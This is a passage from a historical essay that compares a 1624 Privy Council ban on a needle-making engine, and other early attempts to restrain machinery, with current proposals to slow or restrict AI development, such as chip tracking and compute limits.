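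Historians have offered other explanations for the collapse of these regulations, such as a growing tolerance of private profit or the weakness of a state with no paid local officials. Gendron accepts that the state was weak, but argues that people would not have fought so hard over rules that nobody enforced, and that the Council actively helped to loosen them. His findings show that fear of unemployment could be a reason to open a trade to more people as well as to close it. He writes about textile regulation, not machinery, so this is not evidence that the Crown would have welcomed an engine.

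### Growth and machinery before 1688

This fits poorly with the chronology in *Why Nations Fail*. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William of Orange, as the turning point. They argue that from then on, power was spread widely enough that no single group could block a rival's innovation. Gendron agrees that letting more people take part in the economy helped growth, but he finds that the Crown and its Council gradually opened it up between 1550 and 1640.

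Economic change had also begun well before the revolution. London grew about tenfold between 1500 and 1700, and iron consumption per head was rising from around 1500. The stocking frame was already spreading. Both Cromwell and Charles II had chartered the framework knitters, although Acemoglu and Robinson describe Cromwell as a dictator and Charles as a would-be absolute monarch. By then an organised trade supported the frame, which may have mattered more than the type of government.

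Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that there was earlier growth. They write that English wages were already high and rising in the seventeenth century, and that merchants who had made money in the Atlantic trade helped to overthrow James II. They argue that growth under extractive institutions eventually stops, and that the revolution of 1688 made England's growth last. They point to the jump in patents after 1760, and to the secure property rights, better transport and easier credit that preceded it. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves more than seventy years between the revolution and the jump in patents, and makes the revolution one step in a longer process.

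The argument that poor people's jobs needed protection also remained persuasive after 1688. In 1701 Parliament banned the wearing of Asian silks and printed cottons, in an act "for the more effectual imploying the poor", and in 1721 it extended the ban to cottons printed in England. The wool manufacturers then tried to stop English producers from mixing cotton with linen, but producers in and around Manchester petitioned against them, and in 1736 Parliament confirmed that the mixed cloth was legal. Acemoglu and Robinson see this as an example of the new institutions at work, because the threatened industry could not shut out its new competitor.

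The comparison with the needle engine supports part of their case. The Manchester producers could defend themselves, while the foreigners who ran the engine had gone into hiding and apparently had nobody to speak for them. But the poor clothiers of Rochdale had found a powerful earl to plead for them under Elizabeth I, a century before the 1688 revolution. Access to decision-makers seems to have mattered in both periods, though it probably became easier to get without a patron after 1688.

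Mokyr (2020) argues in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?* that innovation before the Industrial Revolution destroyed some jobs, such as those of scribes after the invention of printing, but was too weak to affect growth much and so had limited power to disrupt. Acemoglu and Robinson could say that it was weak because rulers kept suppressing it. But if most inventions changed little, most rulers had little to fear from them, and fear becomes a less convincing explanation for thousands of years of stagnation. The slow spread of the stocking frame, which left hand knitters in business for generations, fits Mokyr's view better.

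### What displaced workers stood to lose

*Why Nations Fail* presents the displaced knitters mainly as a threat that a ruler might fear. Acemoglu has since written more about workers' losses. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) discuss the English economist David Ricardo, who changed his mind about machinery shortly after 1819 and added a chapter on it to his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1821. They note that wages, diet and public health were appalling in 1830s Manchester, even though it was one of the most innovative places in the world, and that prosperity probably spread more widely only after about 1850. They also quote an estimate by Mokyr and colleagues that wages took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity.

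In his 1997 paper Mokyr was more sceptical of Ricardo's worry that machinery could cause unemployment if employers paid for it with money they would otherwise have spent on wages. He replied that nineteenth-century Britain had no lasting rise in unemployment of this kind. The two positions are compatible, because everyone in a country can have work while wages stay low for decades. Mokyr himself observed that older craftsmen mostly stayed out of the factories, which relied on children and teenagers, and that knowing their children would adapt was no comfort to the old.

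## What the case can and cannot show about restraining AI

People on all sides of debates about AI use the history of machinery as evidence of what governments can achieve. They almost never cite the needle order, and none of the writing on AI discussed below mentions it. Articles about automation and jobs occasionally mention Lee's patent. People who write about restraining AI mostly argue from the Luddites (the English machine-breakers of the 1810s), nuclear weapons or lists of abandoned technologies.

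### Who cites the two stories

The World Bank's 2019 report on the changing nature of work and the World Economic Forum's *Automation anxiety dates back to the late 16th century* (2020) both use Lee's story to show that fear of automation is very old. The Forum's article discusses the refused patent alongside today's worries about AI and jobs, and the engine line that Ford automated in 1950. Lee's story is weak evidence for this point because the queen's speech appears so late in the historical record. The needle order would support the same point with a document from 1624.

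Conversable Economist's *The story of William Lee and his knitting machine* (2019) draws a different lesson, that a technology which cannot flourish in one country may move to another. But nobody had banned Lee's frames in England, so his move to Rouen is not evidence that inventors flee prohibitions.

Neither story appears in the list kept by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* covers three cases in detail: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The needle operators don't fit, since they used their machine until the state intervened. The Privy Council might fit if it gave up cheap needles out of concern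 for the poor, but not if it was protecting itself from unrest. The order doesn't make clear which motive it had.

Nuclear history is a much more common precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how researchers use it and finds that they mostly draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

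### Whether people undercount restraint

Matthijs Maas, who researches AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) for a wider search for cases of technological restraint. He defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from use. He writes that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological "death dust", and Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb never got past planning.

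Maas thinks people underestimate how often technologies are restrained. They remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, but tend to overlook machines that nobody built, or to assume that those machines could never have worked. If he is right, restraint was more common than the familiar record suggests, and people who conclude from that record that nobody could hold back AI are too pessimistic. But he also says that AI lacks several features that helped restraint in the past, such as a single institution in charge or a long development period with nothing to sell along the way. In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, the version he posted on a discussion forum, he adds that he does not yet think restraining AI is warranted.

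Maas's essay mentions neither the needle engine nor Lee. He has also compiled a preliminary longlist of about 160 candidate cases and rated how strong the restraint was in each and how well it transfers to AI. This is probably the catalogue most likely to include the needle engine, though he warns that many of the cases need much more analysis.

One reader replied that some of the cases may reflect weak technology rather than choice. Maas had written that electric cars lost their share of the American market because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. The reader thought poor batteries were a far more likely cause, and suggested that battery energy density had risen about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Someone else answered that the two explanations overlap, since people saw electric cars as feminine partly because of their short range. This is a serious objection to any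 count of cases, because the failure of a poor product is not evidence of restraint.

It applies to the needle engine too, which may have failed even without the order. Orders also survive in archives more often than evidence of evasion does, which creates a bias in the opposite direction to the one Maas describes. Gendron finds that between 1550 and 1640 the Crown weakened or deliberately did not enforce rules on quality, industrial organisation and labour in the textile trades. A surviving rule from this period is therefore poor evidence that anybody obeyed it.

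The closest parallel in Maas's essay is the English sawmill. He writes that inventors and investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. If he is right, a ban can work without inspectors if it makes investors nervous. The needle order could have worked the same way without leaving any record of a seizure, though there is no evidence that it did.

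### Whether restrictions on profitable machines fail

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, are more doubtful about restriction. They ask whether AI that can replace human workers would make the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year, and consider regulation as one thing that might prevent it. Their main historical example is England's bans on the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left anyway. The government lifted the bans in the 1840s, by which time they looked futile.

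Erdil and Besiroglu think it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth, for two further reasons. The possible gains give every government a strong reason to allow AI. Better software and hardware also keep making AI cheaper to train, so enforcement would need more and more surveillance. They expect a result like that of nuclear arms control, where states cooperate but have not stopped weapons from spreading.

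The export bans are a narrow test of whether a technology can be restrained. England was trying to keep the machines from foreigners, not to stop people from using them, and everyone could see from its own factories what the machines were worth. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that it is much easier to prevent an innovation than to prevent its spread, because other countries can copy a design once it exists. The export bans attempted the harder task, as did the needle order if the engine came from abroad, as Donald believes. Neither is good evidence about stopping a technology before anyone has built it. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves call the historical record sparse, since few if any earlier technologies could have raised output tenfold.

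### Industrial history as a warning against delay

Opponents of slowing AI also use the Industrial Revolution to warn about lost prosperity. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, does so in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*. The essay disputes the claim that British workers waited half a century for higher wages, because believing it gives legislators a reason to slow AI down. It cites research finding that workers' share of income changed little between 1820 and 1870, and that productivity grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year from 1770 to 1830, which left few gains to share.

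The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) also doubts that machinery impoverished workers, and blames expensive food, war and tariffs for their slow gains. It argues that mass unemployment caused by AI would be unprecedented but not impossible. Past & Present's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* describes how machines destroyed hand-spinning work on a large scale. A booklet of 1780 proposed taxing the spinning machines because they replaced workers. The Privy Council does not seem to have considered such a tax for needle-making.

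At ITIF's figure of 0.4 per cent a year, a ten-year halt in growth would have left output per worker only about 4 per cent lower than otherwise. At the 30 per cent a year that Erdil and Besiroglu discuss, output would grow nearly fourteenfold in the same period. If such growth is possible, delaying AI could sacrifice far more output than delaying a needle engine or a spinning machine, and people would have far more reason to break the rules.

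Other writers predict that resistance will fail. Marginal Revolution's *The Luddites Were the First to Attack AI* (2026) argues that the Luddites lost because programmable looms brought patterned clothes to the masses. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* similarly argues that buyers of cheap cloth far outnumbered the skilled workers it harmed. But the 1812 reward notice that Transformer quotes concerns five broken stocking frames, not programmable looms. Stocking frames were descendants of Lee's machine. Transformer also concedes that the lawyers, doctors and writers whom AI threatens have much more political influence than the Luddites had.

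These are predictions about who will win. *Dream machine* (2026), which traces complaints about new technology in music back to 1906, rejects the inference that people are wrong to resist because people have always resisted. In *Automation Anxiety*, Susskind (2025) says that earlier workers had legitimate grievances, though they were wrong to fear that work would run out. The needlemakers may have been right about the bad wire whether or not the order helped them.

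### The needle engine and AI compared

The Privy Council dealt with harm that had already happened, so it could wait for a complaint and then investigate. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments would need to prevent the training of AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, or help to build others that could, because containing them afterwards would be far harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the same view, and adds that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. A government restraining AI would have to act before there was any harm to investigate.

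The engine's operators were also an easy target, since they apparently had nobody to speak for them. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby hard against restraint, and the public may come to depend on their products. Even a fully successful ban on the needle engine would therefore be weak evidence that a government could overrule some of the richest companies in the world.

The operators' disappearance shows how a ban can be evaded. The Privy Council extended the ban beyond the City, which closed the gap in jurisdiction that had let the operators ignore the aldermen, but this did not help anyone find them. A country justice could act only if he knew of an engine in his district. The operators could move it, or abandon it and build another, since they knew how it worked. They were most exposed when they sold their needles, because a buyer could at least discover that the metal was bad.

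Training a leading AI model is harder to hide. Barnett estimates that it requires 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. A handful of factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. He describes a system in which governments would track these chips, gather them in monitored sites and ban training runs above a set amount of computation. But once a model exists, a few chips are enough to run it, and the files of the largest openly available models fit on an ordinary hard drive, at about one terabyte. Nobody can yet prove that every copy of a model is gone, whereas an official could confirm that a needle engine had been destroyed by looking at it.

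Training may also become easier to hide. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. With the same chips and training time, a job that needs 100,000 chips would need only 100 after a little over six years at the lower rate, or less than two years at the higher rate. A hundred chips would fit in one of Long Crendon's barns. Barnett therefore thinks governments would also have to restrict some AI research, perhaps by tracking the fairly small number of people who can advance the field. But those people could move abroad, as Lee did.

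Borders matter more for AI than they did for needles. James I could order a search in his own dominions, and if foreign makers kept the technique, England lost some trade. A country that stops developing AI while others continue may fear for its security. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a proposal for the United States and China to pause together in 2035 and restart in 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. It concludes that such an agreement holds only while each side still has time to respond if the other secretly moves ahead. The Privy Council did not have to reassure a rival, and it issued its order less than two months after forwarding the petition.

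The Council left enforcement to local justices, whereas Barnett's system would need chip monitoring, inspectors with access to sensitive sites and, in extreme cases, a credible threat of military force. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties despite their mutual distrust. Those treaties are a much better precedent for this kind of verification than the Council's actions.

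### Protecting jobs and preventing catastrophe

A ban that protects jobs can leak and still do most of its work. Suppose that twenty workshops want to use a forbidden engine and that each has a 5 per cent chance of getting away with it, independently of the others. On average one workshop succeeds, and the hand-makers keep nearly all of their trade. Now suppose that a single success is a catastrophe. The chance of at least one is

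1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64

The numbers are invented, but they show how the same quality of enforcement can be good enough for one purpose and far too weak for the other. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* raises this problem when comparing AI with nuclear power. Two power plants produce roughly twice the waste of one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. Even rules as effective as those on nuclear power might therefore not be enough for AI.

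The needle order is evidence that a government tried to protect jobs by suppressing a machine. It is weak evidence that the attempt worked, and even weaker evidence that a government could prevent a catastrophe this way. The operators' escape does not prove that restraint is hopeless either. They stood to gain from their machine whatever happened to the hand-makers, but a state that built an uncontrollable AI would suffer with everyone else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that this shared danger could lead countries to accept a moratorium out of self-interest.

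Today's calls to slow AI come from people worried about jobs and people worried about safety, as Cognitive World's *Three Approaches to Slowing AI Down* observes. The two concerns may call for different laws. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a possible rule against using AI in courtrooms or hospitals without human supervision. Such a rule could keep lawyers and doctors in work for years, but it would not stop anyone from training a more dangerous model.
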